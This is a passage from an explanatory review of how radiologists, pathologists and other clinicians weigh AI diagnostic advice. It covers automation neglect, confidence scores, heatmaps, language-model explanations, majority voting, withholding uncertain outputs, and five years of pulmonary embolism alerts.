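The AI's factor is the number by which its evidence should multiply the odds, such as the 21 in the example. A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would give the AI (b) and their own opinion (d) a weight of 1 each, and would use a factor that allowed for any overlap. The team estimated b as 0.26 and d as 0.88 from the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without the AI. In the example, these weights give odds of (3/7)^0.88 × 21^0.26, or about 1.05. That is a probability of 51%, which is too low whether the right answer is 70% or 90%.

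The team calls this underweighting "automation neglect". Neglect cannot by itself explain why accuracy fell in the middle range, because a radiologist who gives good advice too little weight still adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. If the adjustment changes her decision, the new decision is the one that all the evidence supports.

The best-fitting explanation was that the radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, which can move their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist's estimate is 50% and the AI's is 30%, again with a base rate of 10%. If the AI has already used everything she saw, she should come down to 30%. But 30% is well above the base rate, so if she treats it as fresh evidence, it seems to support the finding. With the estimated weights, she would go up to 59%. Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern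 in their data: when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average probability rose, although the best use of both opinions would have lowered it.

The team then sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist wrongly assumed independence:

| Effect of assuming independence | Share of readings | Observed change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
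| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.002, so the AI appeared to make almost no difference on average.

Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The team grouped the readings partly by the radiologists' unaided estimates, and a radiologist who gives an unusually low 3% on one day will probably give a higher figure on another day, with or without the AI. If the finding is absent, the higher figure is less accurate. The same problem affects the team's result that the AI made radiologists less accurate when they had been confident that a finding was absent. The fall in accuracy when the AI was unsure is better evidence, because those readings were grouped by the AI's estimate, which stays the same from one reading to the next. The team used other radiologists' readings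 of the same case to reduce the problem in the fitted model.

The evidence that radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own opinions is also weaker than it first appears. The main estimates use the radiologists' probabilities as reported. After the team corrected these probabilities to match how often the findings were actually present, the weight on the AI rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own opinion fell to 0.64, making them almost equal. The model that assumed independence still fitted better than its rivals, so the evidence that the radiologists ignored the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they were biased against the AI.

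The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. The data therefore do not support another explanation Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists were afraid of missing something and so raised their estimates when the AI's was higher but never lowered them.

The team concludes that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors. In *RSNA's Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans (2025)*, a release from the Radiological Society of North America, Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped design the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol also call for clearly separate roles. For airspace opacity, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that radiologists should be involved in about half of cases if a missed finding is very harmful, mostly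 without the AI. But this calculation considers one finding at a time. A real X-ray can show several, and a hospital cannot easily hide the AI's opinion on one finding while acting on its opinion on another.

### Do people really multiply odds?

The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 describe the radiologists' answers, but not necessarily how they reached them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested several models of how people change their minds after receiving AI advice. Its 377 participants were US residents, not clinicians. In each of 160 rounds, a participant saw a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the estimate.

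On average, the participants moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's recommendation. They moved furthest when it contradicted a strong opinion, and less when they had been unsure. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor usually shifts unsure opinions more than strong ones. A factor of 3, for example, raises 50% to 75% but 5% to only 14%. The kind of model that Agarwal's team used therefore predicted the participants' answers less well than two models that do not multiply odds.

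The AI's recommendation had little effect when it agreed with what participants already thought. Once they thought there was a 62% chance that the person was over 21, an "over 21" recommendation no longer moved them on average. If they had treated the recommendation as independent evidence, it should have made them more confident. They behaved more as if it added no information, which is the reverse of the error that Agarwal and colleagues infer for radiologists.

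The tasks may explain the difference. The radiologists saw a probability, but the participants saw only a label, which gives someone who already agrees with it no number to move towards. Guessing ages is also much simpler than reading an X-ray with a patient's history. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the fitted weights describe how radiologists reason, but it cannot show what they do instead.

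### Which radiologists benefit?

About 48% of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment became more accurate with the AI. A hospital would like to know in advance which radiologists will improve. The researchers released their data as Collab-CXR, and others have since looked for ways to predict this.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2024 analysis of 140 of the radiologists by Yu and colleagues found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted how much a radiologist would benefit from it. In the brain tumour study, more experienced radiologists were significantly more accurate than less experienced ones only when they had the model's help. This is weak evidence that they used the model better, because the study had only 11 radiologists and Ruffle and colleagues do not report testing whether the effect of experience differed with and without the model.

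Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists and added a measure of how well they knew their own ability. The measure is the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and how often they were right, so one who is 95% confident on average but right 88% of the time has a gap of 7 points. For each case a radiologist read, Martin measured their ability and confidence from their other cases, so that one bad reading couldn't make them look both less able and more improved.

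Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose gaps were one standard deviation smaller gained an extra 0.49 percentage points from the AI (p = 0.026). Among radiologists with similar gaps, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained an extra 0.69 points (p = 0.005). When Martin looked at accuracy alone, its association with gain was about half as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

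A radiologist who knows how often she is wrong is plausibly better at judging when to take advice. But among overconfident radiologists with the same accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy are also less confident, so they may benefit just because they follow the AI more often. The association with the gap was no longer significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration, or when he looked only at readings with the clinical history, which are closest to normal practice (p = 0.24 in both cases).

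Accuracy is a strange measure of ability in these data because most of the 15 kinds of finding Martin included were rare. Agarwal and colleagues' prevalence figures imply that only about 6% of the findings were present, so someone who called every finding absent would have been right about 94% of the time. The radiologists were right 90% of the time, so more than a third of their errors must have been false alarms. The "less able" radiologists who gained most may have been those who raised the most false alarms, since the AI was most helpful when it was confident that a finding was absent.

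Martin also found that average accuracy was 0.52 percentage points higher with the AI, which seems to contradict the original result. But he counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%, and he included all 15 findings. Agarwal and colleagues measured how far each probability was from the panel's verdict, mainly for two findings. Either way, the average benefit was small, and the differences Martin found between radiologists are too small to help a hospital choose which of them should have the AI.

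### How one reader can make both mistakes

Other experiments show clinicians relying on AI too much. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed cancers. RSNA describes an experiment in which physicians were right only about a quarter of the time when the AI's advice was wrong. The same clinician can accept wrong advice and reject correct advice without changing how much weight she gives the AI, so these results need not mean that some clinicians are too trusting and others too sceptical.

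Consider a radiologist with the weights from the chest X-ray experiment, for a finding with a base rate of 10%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that their typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as costly as a miss, so she recommends follow-up when the probability is above one third. The AI gives 70% for both of these patients:

| Finding | Her first estimate | Her final estimate | Her decision | Result |
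|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 5% | 14% | No follow-up | Under-reliance |
| Absent | 20% | 39% | Follow-up | Over-reliance |

She gives the AI the same low weight in both cases. For the first patient, its correct advice is not enough to change her mind. For the second, she already had almost enough doubt to act, so wrong advice is enough to make her do so even at that low weight. If she gave the AI more weight, she would catch more findings like the first patient's but also make more mistakes like the one with the second. To reduce both kinds of error, she would have to respond differently to good and bad advice.

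The experiments also measure different things. Agarwal's weights are averages over all the cases, including many on which the AI was useful. The mammography and pathology experiments in the previous section focused on readings in which the algorithm was wrong. A radiologist can be too sceptical of the AI on average and still do badly when it is wrong, especially if its errors fall on cases that she also finds difficult.

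The form of the advice may also matter. A slider records small movements towards the AI, while a choice between "benign" and "malignant" records only complete switches. A label also omits whether the algorithm's estimate was 55% or 95%. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which changing the displayed confidence score changed people's judgments. But none of the clinician experiments described here gave some participants probabilities and others labels for the same cases, so we don't know how much of the disagreement the form of the advice explains.

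In the chest X-ray experiment, committing to an answer first did not appear to make radiologists more resistant to the AI's advice. The 35 who had already assessed every case without the AI moved towards its estimates about as far as the 159 who had not. However, those 35 gave their first answers in an earlier block of 50 cases, so the result may not apply when clinicians see the algorithm's answer straight after giving their own.

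Financial incentives do not seem to explain the difference either. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy. These radiologists moved their assessments further towards the AI's than the others did, but the AI did not improve their accuracy any more than it did the others'. The bonus may have made them pay more attention to the AI's estimates without helping them tell when those estimates were useful. The extra movement is also uncertain, because a joint test of all the bonus's effects on how closely radiologists matched the AI was not significant (p = 0.17).

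### Measuring both at once

To measure both kinds of mistake, an experiment would have to record how the same clinicians respond to correct and incorrect advice on the same cases. Each clinician would first read every case twice without the algorithm, some weeks apart, to show how often she changes her mind without advice. In a third reading, she would see correct or incorrect advice, assigned at random as the previous section suggested. She would give both a probability and a decision each time, so that researchers could see small shifts in her probability as well as changes in her decision.

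The researchers could then calculate both measures from the first section, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, for the same clinician. They could also randomly withhold the clinical history, as Agarwal and colleagues did, to see whether clinicians give the algorithm less weight when its evidence overlaps more with their own. Giving some clinicians probabilities and others labels would test the effect of the format.

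The main difficulty is that the experiment can include only a few wrong answers. If the algorithm is wrong far more often than a real one, clinicians will sensibly learn to distrust it, and the results will not apply to a real department. Suppose it is wrong on 10% of 200 cases, and a clinician working alone would get 15 of those 20 right. If she abandons about half of those correct answers after seeing the algorithm's, the margin of error on that proportion is roughly 25 percentage points either way. Testing thirty clinicians would give a much better estimate for the group, but researchers still could not reliably identify which of them were too trusting.

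## What helps clinicians tell good advice from bad?

To accept more of an algorithm's good advice and less of its bad advice, clinicians need a way to tell the two apart. Researchers have tried showing the model's confidence scores, explaining its outputs, having clinicians read the image first, combining several clinicians' decisions, and withholding outputs that are likely to be wrong.

The effect of each of these aids has to be measured separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose a pathologist accepts 80% of an algorithm's right corrections and 50% of its wrong ones. If an explanation raises those figures to 90% and 65%, it has mainly made her more willing to agree. If it instead changes them to 85% and 30%, she has become better at telling right corrections from wrong ones. Because most of the advice is right, her average accuracy could rise in either case.

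Higher trust doesn't show that explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found that clinicians reported higher trust with explanations in four of seven medical imaging studies. In one study it covers, 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but they could have felt the same about explanations of wrong answers.

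### Confidence scores

A confidence score is meant to help clinicians decide which outputs to check. Most classifiers first give each possible diagnosis a raw score, then convert the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%, using a formula called softmax:

share = e^(raw score of this diagnosis) / sum of e^(raw score) over all diagnoses

For a larynx biopsy, the raw scores might be 2 for carcinoma, 1 for high-grade dysplasia, 0 for low-grade dysplasia and −1 for normal tissue. The shares are then 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The software could display the highest share as its confidence. It could also use the gap between the two highest shares, which is 40 percentage points here. The gap is small when the top two diagnoses have nearly equal scores.

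Neither number is necessarily the chance that the model is right. Doubling all four raw scores would leave the diagnosis unchanged but raise the highest share from 64% to 86%. To find out how often the model is right at a given score, developers group test images by score and count the correct diagnoses. If the model was right on 160 of 200 images with a gap of about 40 points, the software can display "80%" for such images. Doing this for every range calibrates the scores.

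Even a calibrated confidence score can't show a clinician which high-scoring outputs are wrong. Of 1,000 outputs marked "95%", about 50 will be wrong, and the score does not distinguish them from the other 950. A clinician who uses the score to decide which outputs to check closely will probably check these 50 less carefully than she would have without it.

Calibration can also fail on images that differ from the test images. Softmax divides 100% among the diagnoses the model was trained on, so an image of an unlisted tumour type can still produce a high score for one of them. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a model that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from an Australian hospital. It classified one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence.

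Some developers therefore add a second score for how closely an image resembles the training images. The skin-lesion experiment in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* included a case with a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11. In the preregistered experiment, 418 lay people rated how much they trusted the predictions, and their ratings did not become better calibrated over 15 cases. Everyone saw the reliability score, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

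Some evidence on how clinicians respond to confidence scores comes from a 2022 online experiment. In it, 220 physicians in the United States, including 132 radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI tool. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random. Physicians reached the right diagnosis 89% of the time with right advice and 25% of the time with wrong advice. Unlike in the pathology trials, case difficulty cannot explain this gap, because the same X-rays appeared with both kinds of advice. But the experiment did not record how physicians diagnosed without advice, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice doing harm.

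Each piece of advice came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%, which the researchers also picked at random, so it carried no information about whether the advice was right. Higher scores had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnosis. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show whether a calibrated score would have helped them reject the wrong advice. In the larynx trial, the model's confidence was low on every carcinoma it missed, but the less experienced pathologists ignored the warning.

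### Heatmaps and a stated diagnosis

Heatmaps are meant to help clinicians check whether the model used the right part of the image. If the model reports a fracture but the heatmap highlights the edge of the film, the clinician has a reason to doubt the finding. The heatmap is less useful when it highlights the right bone but the model's finding is wrong.

Rainey's team tested heatmaps with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-rays and in some countries also report on them. Each participant received three randomly chosen examinations of the arm or hand. They decided whether each image was abnormal, saw the heatmap and decided again. After the last image in each examination, they saw the model's diagnosis with its percentage confidence and gave a final answer.

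| Participants | Model | Accuracy alone | After heatmaps | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified | Right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified | Wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The heatmaps did not help participants tell the model's right outputs from its wrong ones. Across both groups, accuracy stayed at 49.2% when the model was right and fell from 62.3% to 58.8% when it was wrong. On abnormal examinations, the heatmaps significantly lowered accuracy, from 66% to 58%. The stated diagnosis had a larger effect in both directions. Compared with the unaided answers, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the model was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, though only the rise was statistically significant.

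Some of the rise may not be due to the model. Participants first answered one image at a time, but their final answer covered the whole examination. Seeing all the views together should have helped, because a fracture can be visible from the side but hidden from the front. If it did, the model's diagnosis helped by less than 13.4 points when it was right and hurt by more than 4.8 points when it was wrong.

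Rainey and colleagues used changes in the groups' accuracy to infer whether participants had switched to right or wrong answers, so switches from right to wrong cancel out switches from wrong to right. Students said a heatmap had changed their minds 23.5% of the time, and the AI's diagnosis had done so 32.7% of the time. The figures for qualified radiographers were 14.3% and 19.3%. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points after the heatmaps, so many of the reported switches must have cancelled out, or participants must have overstated how often they switched.

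Qualified radiographers gained about as much as students when the model was right (14.7 points versus 13.0) but lost less than half as much when it was wrong (4.3 versus 9.6). This may mean that experience helped them reject bad advice, but the comparison is based on nine examinations that the model got wrong. Viewing conditions were also poor, with 43% of participants using a mobile phone.

Stated trust fell by 0.7 points in both groups during the study, to 3.4 out of 5 for students and 3.2 for qualified radiographers. Nobody had told the participants the correct answers, so they must have noticed disagreements or odd heatmaps. Lower trust was appropriate for a model that was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. However, participants can learn to distrust a model in general without being able to tell which of its outputs are wrong.

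### Explanations

The experiment with 220 physicians compared two types of explanation. A local explanation concerns the image at hand, and in this experiment it was a box around the suspicious area. A global explanation concerns how the tool works in general. For this type, physicians saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's, with a note that the tool had found the two similar. Three radiologists made all the explanations to imitate a good AI system.

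| Advice | Right diagnosis with a box | Right diagnosis with an example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly worked better than examples when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was not significant, but physicians saw wrong advice only 429 times. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for that difference of about 11 points worse to 6 points better with boxes. Boxes might therefore do as much harm when the advice is wrong as they do good when it is right.

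Physicians also agreed with the tool faster when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right. The researchers measured how far a diagnosis moved towards the advice per second spent on it, and described the faster agreement as reliance without verification. A box shows the physician where to look, which saves time if the abnormality is there but may draw her attention away from the real problem if the advice is wrong.

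The random confidence numbers affected how useful the boxes were. When the advice was correct, non-radiologist physicians did better with boxes than with examples only if the displayed confidence was high, while boxes gave radiologists a clear advantage only if it was low. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were easily swayed by a box shown with high confidence, while radiologists were especially sceptical of an unconvincing example. The researchers had also made the boxes looser and the examples less typical at low confidence, so the number was not the only thing that changed.

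Everyone in this experiment received an explanation, so it cannot show whether either type is better than none. An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), found that explanations helped physicians who were not radiologists, but the benefit came with correct advice.

Explanations written in a specialist's own terms might be easier to check. A dermatologist looks for particular features of a mole, such as an irregular network of pigment, and can disagree when software reports one. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, the explanations increased trust and confidence among 116 clinicians.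 That alone does not show that the clinicians made better decisions.

A 2025 follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, also measured diagnoses. Seventy-six dermatologists looked at 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI system gave explanations than when it gave none, or roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every 36 images. The average cannot show whether the dermatologists accepted more right advice or rejected more wrong advice. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that disagreement made them work harder.

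### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave them all the same 20 published cases to diagnose. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step account of the reasoning.

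The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. The evidence for this is weaker than the headline result:

| Format | Radiologists agreed when the model was right | Radiologists agreed when the model was wrong |
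|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 89% | 28% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92% | 30% |

The figures for the plain diagnosis and the reasoning are calculated from the published percentages, which the researchers split by whether the explanation was correct. The figures for the list measure agreement with its first diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have made radiologists far better at rejecting wrong advice when compared with the list, but not when compared with a plain diagnosis.

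Part of the improvement over the plain diagnosis came from the model being right more often. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 for the plain diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the list. In the cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, clinicians' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 95.8% with the list, and the benefit of reasoning was no longer significant. Reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis of all the cases that adjusted for whether the model was right. The cases the model got wrong also differed between formats, so some of the list's apparent harm may be due to harder cases.

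The list may still be a risky format. Spitzer and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people shown a list of possible causes of a problem overlooked causes missing from it, and longer lists seemed more complete. A radiologist shown five diseases may not consider a sixth. The researchers also acknowledge that when a language model gives step-by-step reasoning, the reasons are not always the ones that produced its answer. A clinician can therefore find the argument sound without learning how the model reached its answer.

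Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a survey would have given a hospital little basis for choosing between them.

Earlier research shows no consistent benefit from explanations. The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In a few studies, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong or raised their acceptance when it was right.

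Clinicians may not look at explanations that they have to open. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority voting of doctors improves appropriateness of AI reliance in pathology*, gave pathologists software that marked dividing cells. Clicking on a mark opened a card with a heatmap, confidence scores, the likely stage of cell division and ten similar cells. On average, participants opened the card for 14.5% of the marks and closed it after about four seconds. Fourteen of the 29 participants never opened a card. A pathologist judges most cells in less time than it takes to read a card.

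### Reading the image before seeing the advice

Clinicians who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the algorithm's answer have an independent opinion to compare with it. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for features like this that make people think before they accept advice. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites an experiment in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance, even when they also had explanations.

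There is also evidence against delaying the algorithm's advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic software's suggestions significantly improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly improved it if they came later. Gu and colleagues warn that forcing doctors to wait or think first, especially when they are short of time, could turn them against the algorithm and lead them to dismiss correct advice.

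These findings are compatible, because a clinician anchored on her own diagnosis may resist all advice, good and bad. The pathologist from the first section read 100 slides and got 80 right on her own. She then accepted 11 useful changes and three harmful ones, which brought her to 88. If anchoring on her first answer halved both numbers, she would get only 84 right on average. Reading the slides before seeing the advice would improve her accuracy only if it prevented more harmful changes than useful ones.

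Examining an image before seeing the advice is not enough to protect clinicians from bad advice. All 220 physicians in the chest X-ray experiment examined the X-ray first, though they did not have to write down a diagnosis, and they were still right only a quarter of the time when the advice was wrong. The radiographers in Rainey's study did commit to an answer first, and wrong advice still seemed to lower their accuracy. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did not seem more resistant to the AI's advice when they had first assessed the cases alone. None of these experiments randomly assigned clinicians to commit or not to commit to an answer before seeing the same advice, which is the comparison a hospital would need.

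Another drawback is the extra time. The physicians in the chest X-ray experiment spent about 20 seconds per case on the advice after their first look, or 17 minutes over 50 X-rays, though they would have needed some of that time no matter when the advice appeared. Eight of the 29 participants in Gu's experiment worked this way without being told to, keeping the algorithm's marks hidden most of the time and switching them on briefly for each image. Some pathologists might therefore accept it as a routine.

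### Asking several pathologists

A pathologist who is unsure about a slide often shows it to colleagues. Gu's team tested a simple version of this, in which several pathologists use the algorithm separately and the majority decides. If one of three pathologists accepts the algorithm's mistake, the other two outvote her.

Thirty-two people from ten US medical centres (18 qualified pathologists, ten residents and four medical students) looked for dividing cells in 48 images of meningiomas, first without the algorithm and then, at least three months later, with it. Three doctors had identified 88 dividing cells in the images with the help of a special stain. The researchers excluded three participants who hardly used the algorithm, then drew 100 random groups of each size and counted their votes by computer.

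| | One pathologist | Three | Nine | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful corrections accepted (relative AI reliance) | 78% | 85% | 88% | – |
| Correct judgments kept against wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 74% | 96% | 97% | – |
| Marked cells that were dividing | 82% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Dividing cells found | 82% | 84% | 85% | 84% |

Voting improved both kinds of reliance, so it did more than make groups more or less likely to follow the algorithm. The effect on accuracy was smaller. Groups of five or more marked significantly fewer false cells than individuals, but groups of three did not, and no group size found significantly more dividing cells. The algorithm alone marked fewer false cells than any group in the table.

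The rise from 74% to 96% probably exaggerates the benefit of groups. The 74% covers every judgment that one pathologist got right alone when the algorithm was wrong, while the 96% covers only those that most of a group's members got right alone, which were probably easier. If three pathologists each kept a correct judgment 74% of the time, independently, a majority would keep it about 83% of the time. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they treat the 100 groups as independent although the groups share many members.

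Voting does not help when most of the group accepts the same mistake. Cells that the algorithm wrongly marked received more votes than other false candidates, but most got votes from less than half the group. More of them could receive a majority if the algorithm were more persuasive or if its errors looked more like real dividing cells.

Each participant took about 23 minutes to read the 48 images with the algorithm, so a vote among three would take about 70 minutes of pathologists' time and a vote among nine almost three and a half hours, plus the time to organise it. Gu and colleagues suggest using three pathologists for straightforward cases and adding more where the algorithm's confidence is low or people often make mistakes. Many departments could not spare even three for every tumour. A hospital could instead save the vote for cases where the first pathologist's diagnosis differs from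 the algorithm's, but their analysis did not test this, and it would miss cases where both make the same error.

### Withholding uncertain outputs

Software can also act on the confidence score so that clinicians do not have to interpret it. In selective display, the clinician reads every image, but the software shows its output only when the score is above a threshold. In deferral, the software decides high-confidence cases by itself and sends the rest to a clinician.

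Suppose an algorithm is confident on 700 of 1,000 biopsies and right on 679 of those. It is less confident on the other 300 and right on 210. Hiding its output on those 300 removes 90 of its 111 errors, but also 210 correct answers. If pathologists working alone would get only 180 of the 300 right, they would do better following the algorithm. The decision to hide its output should therefore depend on both its confidence and how accurate clinicians are on the same cases.

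The 21 confident errors remain under either rule. With selective display, clinicians may learn that the outputs they see are usually right, and check them less. With deferral, nobody checks the cases with confident errors, as with the biopsies that Xu and colleagues proposed to exclude from routine work.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI's middling estimates made radiologists less accurate on chest X-rays, which gives some support to selective display. Hiding those estimates might have avoided the harm and kept the benefit of the very low ones, but nobody tested this with the radiologists.

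A version of this idea for mammography appeared at the Radiological Society of North America conference in December 2026. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?*, describes a system with three zones. Positive predictions are reliable in the rule-in zone, and negative predictions are reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

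| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly from unassisted reading. These are conference findings, and Hall gives the sensitivity of the three-zone system as 95% in the article but 93% in its summary. Radiologists certainly provided the unassisted readings. Manisha Bahl, the breast radiologist who presented the work, called for larger reader studies, which suggests that some also read with the system. Hall does not say how many there were, or whether the 95% is their sensitivity or the algorithm's. Hall also does not say how mammograms in the uncertain zone were counted. Leaving them out would make the result look better, because they are the difficult ones.

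The negative predictive values suggest that roughly half the mammograms showed cancer. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, even a radiologist who missed 38% of cancers would have a negative predictive value above 99%. The zones would need new thresholds for that setting. The article gives no separate results for right and wrong advice, so it is unclear whether radiologists rejected more of the system's errors.

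### Which aids improved discrimination?

| Aid | With right advice | With wrong advice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, compared with no help | No change | Slightly less accurate | No better discrimination |
| Stated diagnosis with a confidence score, compared with no help | More accurate | Probably less accurate | More acceptance of both |
| Box, compared with an example X-ray | More accurate | No clear difference | Faster acceptance of both |
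| Step-by-step reasoning, compared with a plain diagnosis | Slightly more agreement | About the same agreement | Little change |
| Majority vote of three, compared with one pathologist | More corrections accepted | More correct judgments kept | Better discrimination by the group |

Only voting clearly improved pathologists' decisions about which advice to accept and which to reject, but it didn't make any individual pathologist a better judge of the algorithm. Step-by-step reasoning may be safer than a list of five diagnoses, but its advantage over a plain diagnosis came at least partly from the model's better answers. The expert-style explanations in dermatology raised average accuracy a little. This could be because clinicians got better at telling good advice from bad, or because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right.

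Reading first and selective display remain promising but unproven. Researchers could test both with the randomized design of the chest X-ray experiment. A test of selective display would have to include wrong advice that the AI gives with high confidence, since clinicians would still see it.

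## How does reliance change in routine clinical use?

Most reader studies last a few weeks or months, and no patient's treatment depends on the answers. In a hospital, clinicians may see the same algorithm's output every working day for years. They can learn from what happens to their patients and order another test when they are unsure, but a mistake may lead to a lawsuit. Any of these differences could change how much they rely on the algorithm.

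### Five years of pulmonary embolism alerts

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. To check for one, doctors order a CT scan with a dye that makes blood vessels look white, and a radiologist searches hundreds of images for dark gaps that may be clots. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a large US health system that introduced software for this task at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, but the figures on agreement come from the 53,880 scans for which the software's output was available.

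When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a heatmap over the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so the software mainly helped with reading scans rather than prioritizing them.

On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative outputs and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected about 30% of positive outputs in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed roughly stable. They overruled 2% to 3% of negative outputs by diagnosing a clot, and this rate held throughout.

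Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned that the flags were usually right, slipped into automation bias, or responded to pressure from the hospital to avoid missed diagnoses. The fall may also have occurred without radiologists changing their minds, because the yearly figures combine sites that started using the software at different times, the software's interface improved, and radiologists joined and left.

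### Why agreement is not accuracy

The change helped patients if the flags that radiologists stopped rejecting were correct, but if the flags were false, more patients received blood thinners they did not need. The study does not show which happened, because nobody independently established which patients had a clot.

An invented example shows how much depends on the software's specificity. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have a clot and the software has a sensitivity of 88%:

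| | Specificity 86% | Specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 132 | 132 |
| False flags | 119 | 17 |
| Share of flags that are false | 47% | 11% |
| Flags rejected, at a 12% rejection rate | 30 | 18 |

If specificity is 86%, radiologists who reject 12% of flags accept 89 false ones even if every rejection is correct. If specificity is 98%, about 12% of flags are false, so radiologists reject about the right number. They could still reject the wrong ones, at worst rejecting 18 real clots and accepting all 17 false flags.

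The 88% and 86% come from a meta-analysis of similar algorithms that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, not from the platform itself. The platform flagged only 10.7% of these scans, so its specificity on them must have been higher than 86%. At 86%, it would have flagged 14% of the patients without a clot and should have flagged a larger share of those with one.

But a small difference in the algorithm's specificity would change whether the radiologists appear to have trusted it appropriately. If 10% of the patients had a clot, which is close to the share the radiologists diagnosed, a 30% rejection rate would match the share of false flags at a specificity of about 96.4%, and a 12% rate would match it at about 98.6%. The radiologists may therefore have been too sceptical in the first year, as those in the chest X-ray experiment seemed to be, or too trusting from the second year on.

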